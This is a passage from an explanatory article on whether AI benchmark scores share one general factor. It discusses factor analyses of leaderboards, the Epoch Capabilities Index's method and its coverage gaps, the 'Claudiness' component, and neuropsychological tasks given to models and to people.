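We also don't know whether the Danish factor is the same as the English one, since two sets of tests can each have a strong general factor. Overall Danish scores correlated only about 0.5 with scores on HELM Lite (12 shared models) and on the Open LLM Leaderboard (15 shared models). With so few models, the margins of error run from about zero to 0.8.

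A survey in the same study also changed the format. Volunteers put everyday requests, covering 100 popular uses of chatbots, to two anonymous models at a time and chose the model whose answers they preferred. There was no answer key. For 18 models, the ranking from these votes correlated about 0.8 with the Danish benchmark scores. This is better evidence of generality than the 75%, because people's preferences are quite different from scores on a citizenship test, though the survey covered only short written exchanges.

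### Whether the general factor is model size

Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in these studies largely stands in for model size. The earlier results lend this some support. The number of parameters correlated 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a single family of models, the amount of training computation explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component (R² > 0.9).

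To test the idea, Kearns used 4,395 models from a later edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are all multiple-choice and range from logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects to recognising sarcasm. Kearns predicted the scores on each subtask from model size alone. The R² ranged from 0.12 for a puzzle about liars to 0.52 for a task about humorous changes to names. Kearns then subtracted these predictions from the scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the positive manifold but not most of it.

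Kearns next compared several factor models. In the simplest, a single factor explained 72% of the common variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences in that factor. Kearns then let size influence the factors directly, and transformed the scores so that differences near the top and bottom of the scale count for more, since scores bunch up near perfect marks and near the level of guessing. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

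Another of Kearns's results undermines this reading. With the transformation but no term for size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the change of scale, not the control for size. Adding size improved the model on two criteria that balance fit against complexity, but the fit was already good without it (an RMSEA of 0.062, against 0.068 with size).

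The prediction test also suggests that the general factor reflects more than model size. Kearns left out each subtask in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the missing subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The squared error, averaged over the 19 subtasks, was 3.561 for predictions from size alone, 1.473 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 1.156 for Kearns's own model. If the components measured only size, they would not have predicted so much better than size alone.

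The advantage of Kearns's model over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the advantage came from a single subtask about the order of events. The held-out subtasks also belonged to the same benchmark as the rest, so the result shows only that abilities estimated from some multiple-choice puzzles carry over to others.

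Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. A better measure might explain more of the general factor. Even if the factor reflected scale entirely, the question of coverage would remain, because we would still need to know whether scale improves persuasion or manual control as much as it improves puzzle solving.

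### Six structures and the dependence that remains

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks instead of total scores. The full set of questions was too large to fit at once, so they repeatedly drew samples of questions, fitted each structure to every sample, and combined the results. They also tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting. They measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

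| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Held-out AUC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
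| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, had the least misfit but predicted poorly, which suggests that it overfit to chance patterns in the samples. A general factor alone reached an AUC of 0.90, so one number per model already predicts well. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.95 and gave the lowest error. These results favour a general factor alongside narrower ones, which is close to what Ilić and Gignac concluded from a different set of tests.

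None of the six structures accounted for all the connections between questions. Each assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its position on the factors is known. This assumption fails if, for example, two questions refer to the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage will get both wrong, whatever its general ability. Hardy and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating, for every pair of questions, how strong a direct link the factors had left unexplained. The links that remained can make a benchmark look more precise than it is, because two linked questions provide less information than two independent ones. They also mean that all six structures are approximations, some more useful than others, and that there is no exact answer to how many factors the leaderboard contains.

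Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size and about 9% to who had submitted the model, a category that also reflects differences in documentation and training. They then measured how consistent the benefit of size is across benchmarks, contributors and types of model. Their reliability measure divides the square of the average slope of score against size by that square plus the variance of the slopes across contexts, so it approaches 1 when the slopes agree. It was 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor.

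This partly supports Kearns, since the general factor rises very consistently with model size. But individual benchmarks do not all follow this pattern, even within one leaderboard. After the researchers controlled for other influences, improvement with size on one benchmark sometimes accompanied worse performance on another.

### Rating the tasks instead of correlating the scores

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that factor analysis needs a suitable population of models and a sufficiently diverse set of tests. Burnell's reasoning factor might have looked quite different without the two davinci models, and a more diverse set of tests might have produced the programming factor missing from HELM.

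Their alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), starts from the tasks. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding what other people think. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question. A simple sum might rate low on every scale, while a question about a medical dispute might rate high on both knowledge and social understanding. For each model being tested, the researchers work out how its success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it would succeed half the time.

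This resembles an item response model, except that a question's difficulty comes from its content rather than from how other models did on it, so adding new models would not change an old model's profile. With 15 models and 63 tasks, the researchers used the ratings to predict success on individual questions. Their predictions were better than those of systems that used the question's text without the rubrics, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the fitting.

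The ratings also show gaps in a battery before any model takes it. If no question rates above a low level for understanding other people, the battery cannot show how models differ in more demanding social tasks. A table of correlations would not reveal this gap. But the ratings alone cannot show whether social understanding correlates with mathematical ability, which requires models' scores on both. The ratings also depend on the researchers' choice of 18 scales, and even a question rated high for social understanding tests it only in writing.

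## What goes into the Epoch Capabilities Index

The studies described so far needed nearly complete score tables, so they could include only benchmarks that most of their models had taken. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this restriction by assuming a single dimension. A model then needs results on only a few benchmarks, so Epoch AI can use a broader battery than the earlier studies did, with agentic tasks, games and some tests with images. Because the index assumes a single dimension, it can't by itself be evidence for one. That evidence has to come from how well the assumption fits the scores and from separate analyses of the same data.

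### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response formula from earlier without the allowance for lucky guesses, and it applies to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point.

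Only the difference between C and D matters, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These two values set the scale for all the others.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, which the formula converts to a predicted score of 72%. For WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, which gives 59%. A model would have to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

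Epoch starts with the scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. It can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. For example, an old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, but models from the years between took some of each. The comparison relies on the easy and hard tests measuring the same thing. If they don't, a point of ECI in 2023 represents a different mix of skills from a point in 2026.

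### How well one number fits

The first fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available, or about a fifth. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three scores or fewer, and the rest had about seven each. The fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues fixed two of these values to set the scale and estimated the other 253 from the scores.

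They say a single number obviously can't capture everything a model can do. They used one anyway because few people had tried to combine benchmarks this way, and they wanted to know whether the simplest version would be informative. They suggest versions with several dimensions as future work, and a later extension of the index has four.

To test the formula, they hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a formula with no information about the models would also explain part of the variance, so the fit within each benchmark is more informative. Within benchmarks, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These averages are for scores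 used to fit the formula, and they leave out benchmarks with few results.

The formula's errors are related to which company made the model, so they are not only noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted from its capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

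Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, each time estimating the yearly pace of progress from the rest. The median was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend much on which of these benchmarks Epoch used. But a random selection has roughly the same mix of skills as the full set, so this check can't detect a skill that the set lacks. Ho and colleagues think the set is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

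### How an unusual benchmark would affect the index

Epoch has since replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. The new version also estimates each benchmark's noise level, which is how far scores scatter around the curve. Benchmarks with steeper slopes and less noise have more influence on the index. For a model near the benchmark's level of difficulty, this influence is roughly proportional to the square of the slope divided by the square of the noise level. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML score.

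This is a sensible way to measure one dimension, but it also limits the effect of any test that measures something else. Suppose Epoch added a persuasion benchmark, and persuasion turned out to be almost unrelated to the other skills. Scores on the benchmark would barely rise with capability and would scatter widely around the curve, so it would get a shallow slope and a high noise level. Like the single social test in the invented battery, it would count mostly as noise and would hardly change any model's ECI.

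Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions are the same. The current list has four entries for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, because each of its two difficulty levels is listed separately for each of two editions. Epoch limits this duplication by using only the newer score when a model has been tested on both editions.

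### How the entry rules shape the battery

The number of benchmarks in the index has grown from 38 to 41 (Epoch AI's *Overview*) and then to 59, covering 264 models (Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*). According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet so easy that the best models get nearly everything right. Benchmarks that Epoch runs itself must also be easy to run, which favours tests that need only text and a computer.

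Scores used in the index must lie between 0 and 1. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0, and tests with known errors in the answer key so that the highest achievable score is 1. It left out WebDev Arena because that benchmark uses Elo ratings, which place players on an open-ended scale according to whom they beat. Elo ratings are a natural way to score debates, negotiations and competitive games, so the rule tends to exclude tests in which a model faces an opponent. Such tests could meet the rule if they were scored by the share of games won against one fixed opponent.

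To be included, a model must have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. This avoids unreliable estimates, but it means that nearly all the included models are general-purpose language models. A program that only plays go, or only controls a robot arm, has no scores on science questions and is excluded. Epoch notes that highly specialised models that do qualify may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Specialised systems are the clearest examples of AI being strong in one ability and weak in others, so a sample without them will look closer to one-dimensional than AI systems as a whole.

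A gap in the pool can last until someone needs the missing tests, as happened with cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Only Cybench and ExploitBench on the current list are clearly cybersecurity tests. Epoch had to gather about fifteen more specialised tests to judge the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The resulting Cyber ECI now uses 34 benchmarks that are not in the general index.

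On the first version of the Cyber ECI, the April edition of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of the Mythos result came from tests such as ExploitBench and the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute. The general index had so few tests of cyber skills that it could hardly have shown a jump confined to them.

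Even the larger set of cyber tests covered skills unevenly. Most measure how well a model can build an attack on a known weakness, and only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly concerns defence. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code that the best models had not nearly mastered, so it relied instead on companies' reports and counts of published vulnerabilities. These were less certain evidence, partly because companies were also spending much more on looking for vulnerabilities.

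### What the 59 benchmarks have in common

The table below groups the benchmarks on the current list by the form of the test. The grouping is based on their names and published descriptions, so the shares are approximate, and a few recent entries are hard to place.

| Form of test | Share of the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written question or problem with one answer | About half | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, Chess Puzzles |
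| Question about an image | A few | GeoBench, Visual Physics Comprehension Test |
| Many steps on a computer | About a third | SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, EBR-bench |
| Live conversation with a person | None | – |
| Contest against a rival player | None | – |
| Handling of real objects | None | – |

The tasks in the index vary much more in length than in form. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one benchmark, MirrorCode, in which a model can work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The index also includes the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates from tasks of different lengths. The benchmarks are therefore no longer all short, though most still are.

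The index includes games, but none with a live opponent. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a model reads a position as a line of text and names the best move, which ends the puzzle. BALROG is a collection of computer games that, according to Epoch AI, scores a model from 0 to 100 by its progress, such as how deep it gets in the dungeons of NetHack. These games can include enemies, but no rival that studies the model's habits and changes tactics.

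*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, tests models on the longest game on the list, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough. A model gets ten playthroughs and can keep notes between them. Epoch chose the game partly because it involves very little spatial reasoning, so weakness with images would not hold models back. This makes it a cleaner test of learning from experience, but also makes it more like the text-based tests that models already take.

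Three other benchmarks deal with the physical world but don't test whether a model can handle objects. PIQA consists of written questions about everyday physical common sense, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test uses pictures, and CadEval tests computer-aided design.

Epoch continues to add benchmarks, mostly of similar kinds. The nine it began tracking in June 2026 covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. They widened the range of subjects but did little to change the medium.

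Other public benchmarks have similar gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six prominent benchmarks with the list of capabilities and tendencies in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The list includes persuasion and deception, long-horizon planning, and control of physical systems. A language model sorted 194,955 questions into these categories, and human experts labelled 597 questions to check the results. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

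The 61.6% partly reflects how the categories are defined, since almost any factual question can count as a test of whether a model makes things up. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety, and without coding tests their collection was unlikely to cover AI development. Three of the six benchmarks (MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam) are on Epoch's list, but none of the six is agentic, so the audit describes the question-and-answer part of the index better than the rest. For that part, it agrees with Hudson's finding that many benchmarks test information processing and none test physical work.

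### Whether the categories that are covered agree

Within the range that Epoch does cover, scores from different fields agree quite closely. Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks, sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated rank correlations for every pair. The median was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category it was 0.79, and for two in different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch's web page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 and in one place swaps the two category figures. The figures here are the ones that Epoch AI gave in its newsletter.)

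This is evidence against strong coverage bias. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, mathematics tests would predict coding tests much less well than they predict other mathematics tests, and vice versa. The earlier formula for comparing batteries gives a correlation of 0.68/0.79, or 0.86, between the general factors of two categories. This is close to the average of 0.83 that Kaufman and colleagues found between cognitive and school tests in people. On this rough estimate, the two factors would share about three quarters of their variance.

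Some of the agreement may come from the way the data were collected. Epoch compared pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. If five models were ranked at random, the rank correlation would be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The results for some individual pairs may therefore mean little, although the median over all pairs is steadier.

The spread of release dates is a more serious problem, and it raised the correlations in Krakauer's data too. The results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement. Epoch acknowledges both problems. It also found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, but this adds little evidence because the index is calculated from those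 benchmarks.

Including models from a wide range of dates raises correlations both between and within categories, which brings the ratio of 0.86 closer to 1. Restricting the analysis to models from a single year would better test whether models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding, but so much data is missing that few pairs of benchmarks would have enough models left.

### The general component and the Claude component

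In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in the index's raw data. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so he first removed benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, he kept the highest score. He then filled each remaining gap with an average of scores from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest. Before averaging, he converted scores to log-odds, which spread out values near 0 and 1.

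The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath. BALROG, which tests models on computer games, had a weight of 0.27, so the general component also extends to tests very different from exams.

Half is much less than the 79% that Zhu found in twelve benchmarks or the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found in eight. A more varied set of benchmarks would lower the share, as in the invented example. The choice of models could also have lowered it, since Burnham's sample had fewer of the very old and weak models that raise every correlation.

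The second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. Tests of multi-step computer tasks had positive weights, including The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). A video test (−0.35), the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (−0.28) and the hardest level of FrontierMath (−0.26) had negative weights. Burnham at first described the pattern as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, and a colleague identified it as Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

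Vision may not be quite the right label for what Claude models lacked, because OSWorld and OSUniverse also require a model to interpret a screen. The difference may depend more on how a model uses images than on whether it can handle them.

Only one of the seven tests that dominate the second component is among the twelve with the largest weights on the first, general component. The general component therefore reflects answering questions, mathematics and coding more than operating a computer or watching a video. Early leaderboards lacked tests like the other six, and an analysis without such tests could not have found the Claude component.

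Filling in the gaps makes the result less certain. Each estimated score is what similar models usually get, so it repeats patterns already in the table. This may have made the first component look stronger than it is. It may also have enlarged the second, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. Unless Burnham filled gaps in the random tables in the same way, the threshold for noise was probably too low.

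Later results from newer models and a different method support the component's existence. Epoch calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. For each field, it keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates a model's capability using only that field's tests. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than their general index implied.

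The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index in mathematics. One point is a small gap, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. These separate indices can show that one company's models lean towards software, but not whether software skills in general improve faster than mathematical ones, because Epoch AI scales all of the indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

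### One deep ability or many that improve together

Burnham gives two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and each must be improved separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them, and the scores still rise together.

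Both have happened before in AI. AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, so the correlations in the last few sections can't decide between them. Like mutualism and Thomson's theory, the contingent explanation produces a general factor without a general ability, but the cause is how companies spend their money, not something inside the models. It also predicts that untested skills will follow the index if developers have worked on them and lag behind if they haven't, however similar they seem to the tested ones.

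Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data could be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy practice tasks for one industry after another if every skill improved without targeted training. But he adds that developers might be buying this data even though the training also carries over well to other tasks.

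The effect of scale is evidence against the contingent explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that within families of models, a larger version trained on similar data usually improves on many benchmarks at once, without the developer having to pay for each improvement separately. However, the training data already covered many of these skills, so the result fits a more limited version of that explanation, in which scale improves whatever skills the data contain.

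Ho and colleagues designed a check to detect developers who tailor their models to particular tests, and it also bears on whether the general factor comes from the choice of tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that at least one major developer had publicly reported with ten that none had. If every gain required targeted work, models should look weaker on the unreported benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's average pace, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size.

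This favours the deep explanation somewhat, but the unreported tests were fairly ordinary. They included software optimisation, story writing and computer-aided design, all of which are close to things that developers train models to do. A developer can also work on a skill without publishing a score for it. The check provides almost no information about skills such as reading a stranger's face or wearing down a negotiator over several weeks.

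Burnham proposes testing whether the general component correlates with scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. He sees two obstacles. First, developers don't publish everything that goes into training, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Second, benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so the unusual tests that become well known are likely to make abilities look more separate than they are.

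## Adding unfamiliar tests and human test-takers

Three analyses from 2026 partly carry out the check Burnham proposes, by changing either the tests or the test-takers. Krakauer added a harder science exam to an older battery. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, gave models tasks that neuropsychologists use to examine patients. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, entered groups of people as if they were models in the kind of table Epoch uses.

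### A fifth exam for an old battery

Krakauer's smaller battery has four tests: MMLU, school arithmetic from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and short programming tasks from HumanEval. The larger one adds GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first component explained 93% of the variance with four tests and 22 models, and 90% with five tests and 19 models. The models' release dates accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a test's scores. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell to 81% for four tests and 77% for five.

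The two batteries look similar on these figures, but Krakauer argues that GPQA Diamond reveals a dimension that the other four tests miss. His main evidence is a measure called effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component holds all the variance and 5 if five components share it equally. He recalculated it as he added models in order of release. According to his text, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 for the four-test battery but rose from 1.3 to 1.9 for the five-test battery as he added reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering.

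The figure of 1.9 conflicts with the rest of the paper. Krakauer's eigenvalues for the 19 models give the five components 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6% of the variance. That makes the effective dimensionality 1.23, which is also the figure he uses in his discussion section. With five tests, it could reach 1.9 only if the first component explained at most 71% of the variance. Krakauer mentions that the paper's GPQA scores have since been expanded, so 1.9 may be left over from a smaller data set. If the end point is 1.23, there is no rise from 1.3 to explain.

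GPQA Diamond also behaves like the other four tests, which makes it a very poor candidate for a separate dimension. Its loading on the first component is about 0.93 or more, so the component accounts for at least about 87% of its variance, compared with 7% for the single social test in the invented battery. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a similar loading of 0.94 in a much larger sample of 156 models, the highest of its ten benchmarks.

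Krakauer considers the rotation of the first component his most consequential result. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the five-test analysis rotates the component's weights by 6.4 degrees, compared with less than one degree at any step in the four-test analysis. But the weights before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical proportions, so the general factor still measures almost the same thing.

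Krakauer's claim that the general factor has recently weakened relies partly on the period from September 2024, when the first component explained only 64% of the variance. That analysis uses four models and the four-test battery, so it provides no evidence about GPQA Diamond. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88, but with so few models his scaling inflates the eigenvalues by a third, and the corrected value is 1.41. Four models can yield at most three eigenvalues above zero, and these must add up to 4, so they average at least 1.33. Random numbers would therefore also often give a second eigenvalue above 1. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

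The two periods before that provide somewhat better evidence. On five tests, the first component's share fell from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released between April and September 2024. Without GPQA Diamond, it still fell from 92% to 80%, so the drop comes mainly from the change of models. Krakauer thinks companies had begun to specialise. The tests may instead have become too easy. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models are near the top of a test, the small differences between them contain more noise. Seven models per period aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

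Krakauer also concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five tests have nearly equal weights on the component, so a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative remainders on others. Five sets of remainders with equal variance would correlate −0.25 on average even if they were pure noise.

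The data still contain hints of narrower abilities. With only the time trend removed, GSM8K correlates 0.90 with HumanEval, and MATH correlates 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, but GSM8K correlates only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. This pattern could reflect a difference between routine procedures and hard reasoning, or it could reflect difficulty alone, since easy tests separate the weaker models from one another and hard tests separate the stronger ones.

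Parallel analysis never supported a second component in Krakauer's data, but it had almost no chance of doing so. The eigenvalues of five tests add up to about 5. With the first at 4.50, the others total only about 0.5, and the second needed 1.48 to pass. A battery in which one component is this dominant can't show whether smaller dimensions exist. Krakauer's best candidate for a smaller dimension comes from a six-test battery that also includes MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. HumanEval's loading on the first component was only about 0.39 there, and the second eigenvalue was 1.49. But that analysis has only nine models, and with so few, the second eigenvalue must exceed 1.92 to be distinguished from noise.

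### Tasks from neuropsychology

The KAIST researchers ran a factor analysis on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. They thought these benchmarks largely measured the same thing and missed simpler abilities that people take for granted, so they built NeuroCognition, a set of three tasks with versions in text and in images.

Raven's matrices are the puzzles from the human batteries. The test-taker sees a 3×3 grid with one cell missing and picks which of eight options completes the pattern. In the text version, strings of letters, digits and symbols replace the figures, and the pattern might involve the number of vowels in each string.

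In the second task, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The test-taker opens boxes until they find the token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The easy version has eight boxes and one token, and the hard version has twelve boxes and two tokens. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the rate of avoidable errors, such as reopening a box already known to be empty.

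The third task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker matches cards by shape, colour or number without knowing which one is the current rule. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row. Completing a rule in ten guesses scores 5/10, and an unfinished rule scores zero.

Ten models took all three tasks. Eleven people took the box and card tasks, and nine took the text puzzles. The models always had the full history of earlier moves in front of them, which removes the need to remember anything, so the researchers tested people both with and without such a history. The box task produced the widest spread:

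| Box task | People, with history | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 boxes, text | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 boxes, text | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 8 boxes, image | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 12 boxes, image | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

Showing the boxes as a picture instead of text made no significant difference to people but a very large difference to some models. Grok 4.1 Fast got a perfect score with eight boxes in text, but with a picture of eight boxes, about 51 of its 64 guesses named a box that did not exist. The model failed to read positions off the grid, so this result doesn't measure how well it would have searched if it had read them correctly. The best models misread the grid less often and more often made the errors that the task is meant to detect, such as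 opening boxes that could no longer hold a token.

The puzzles show the same reversal. People averaged 81% on a picture version in an earlier study but about 43% on the text version. GPT-5 scored 54% on the multiple-choice text puzzles and 28% on the picture puzzles. The best model score on the picture puzzles was 49%, from the freely available Qwen3-VL-235B, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Models did best on card sorting, where several reached the human range.

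### How far the new tasks follow the general factor

The researchers correlated the models' scores with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. They did not include their tasks in the factor analysis, for which ten models would have been too few. For NeuroCognition as a whole, the correlation was 0.86, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Models that do well on science questions and coding therefore also tend to do well at finding tokens and sorting cards, which supports a broad general factor.

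The picture puzzles are a large exception within the combined score, correlating only 0.09 with the same average. Test noise explains little of this low correlation. On 140 questions, chance gives scores a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, while the ten models' scores have one of about 13, so chance accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The small number of models is a bigger problem, since the confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The settings also differed, because the researchers switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on the puzzles after both had used up their output limits and done worse with it on.

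Scores on the picture puzzles correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of abstract grid puzzles, which suggests that the picture puzzles measure something real. But only six models had both scores, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while none of the others passed 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation would be about 0.65.

The study's most reliable finding suggests that the general factor from the ten standard benchmarks, which use text, extends much better to unfamiliar text tasks than to pictures. If so, coverage depends more on the medium of a task than on the mental ability it is named after, since a model can pass a "working memory" test in one medium and fail it in the other. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the tasks were. The researchers generated new text puzzles, but the card test dates from the 1940s and psychologists have written about it at length,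 so models may well have learned the rules from their training text.

The human volunteers largely agreed about which versions of the tasks were harder, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of people. The order of difficulty was similar for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose correlations with people were 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. A difficulty scale that fits people can therefore be wrong for most models, which is a problem for any index that ranks both.

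### Why average people came out above experts

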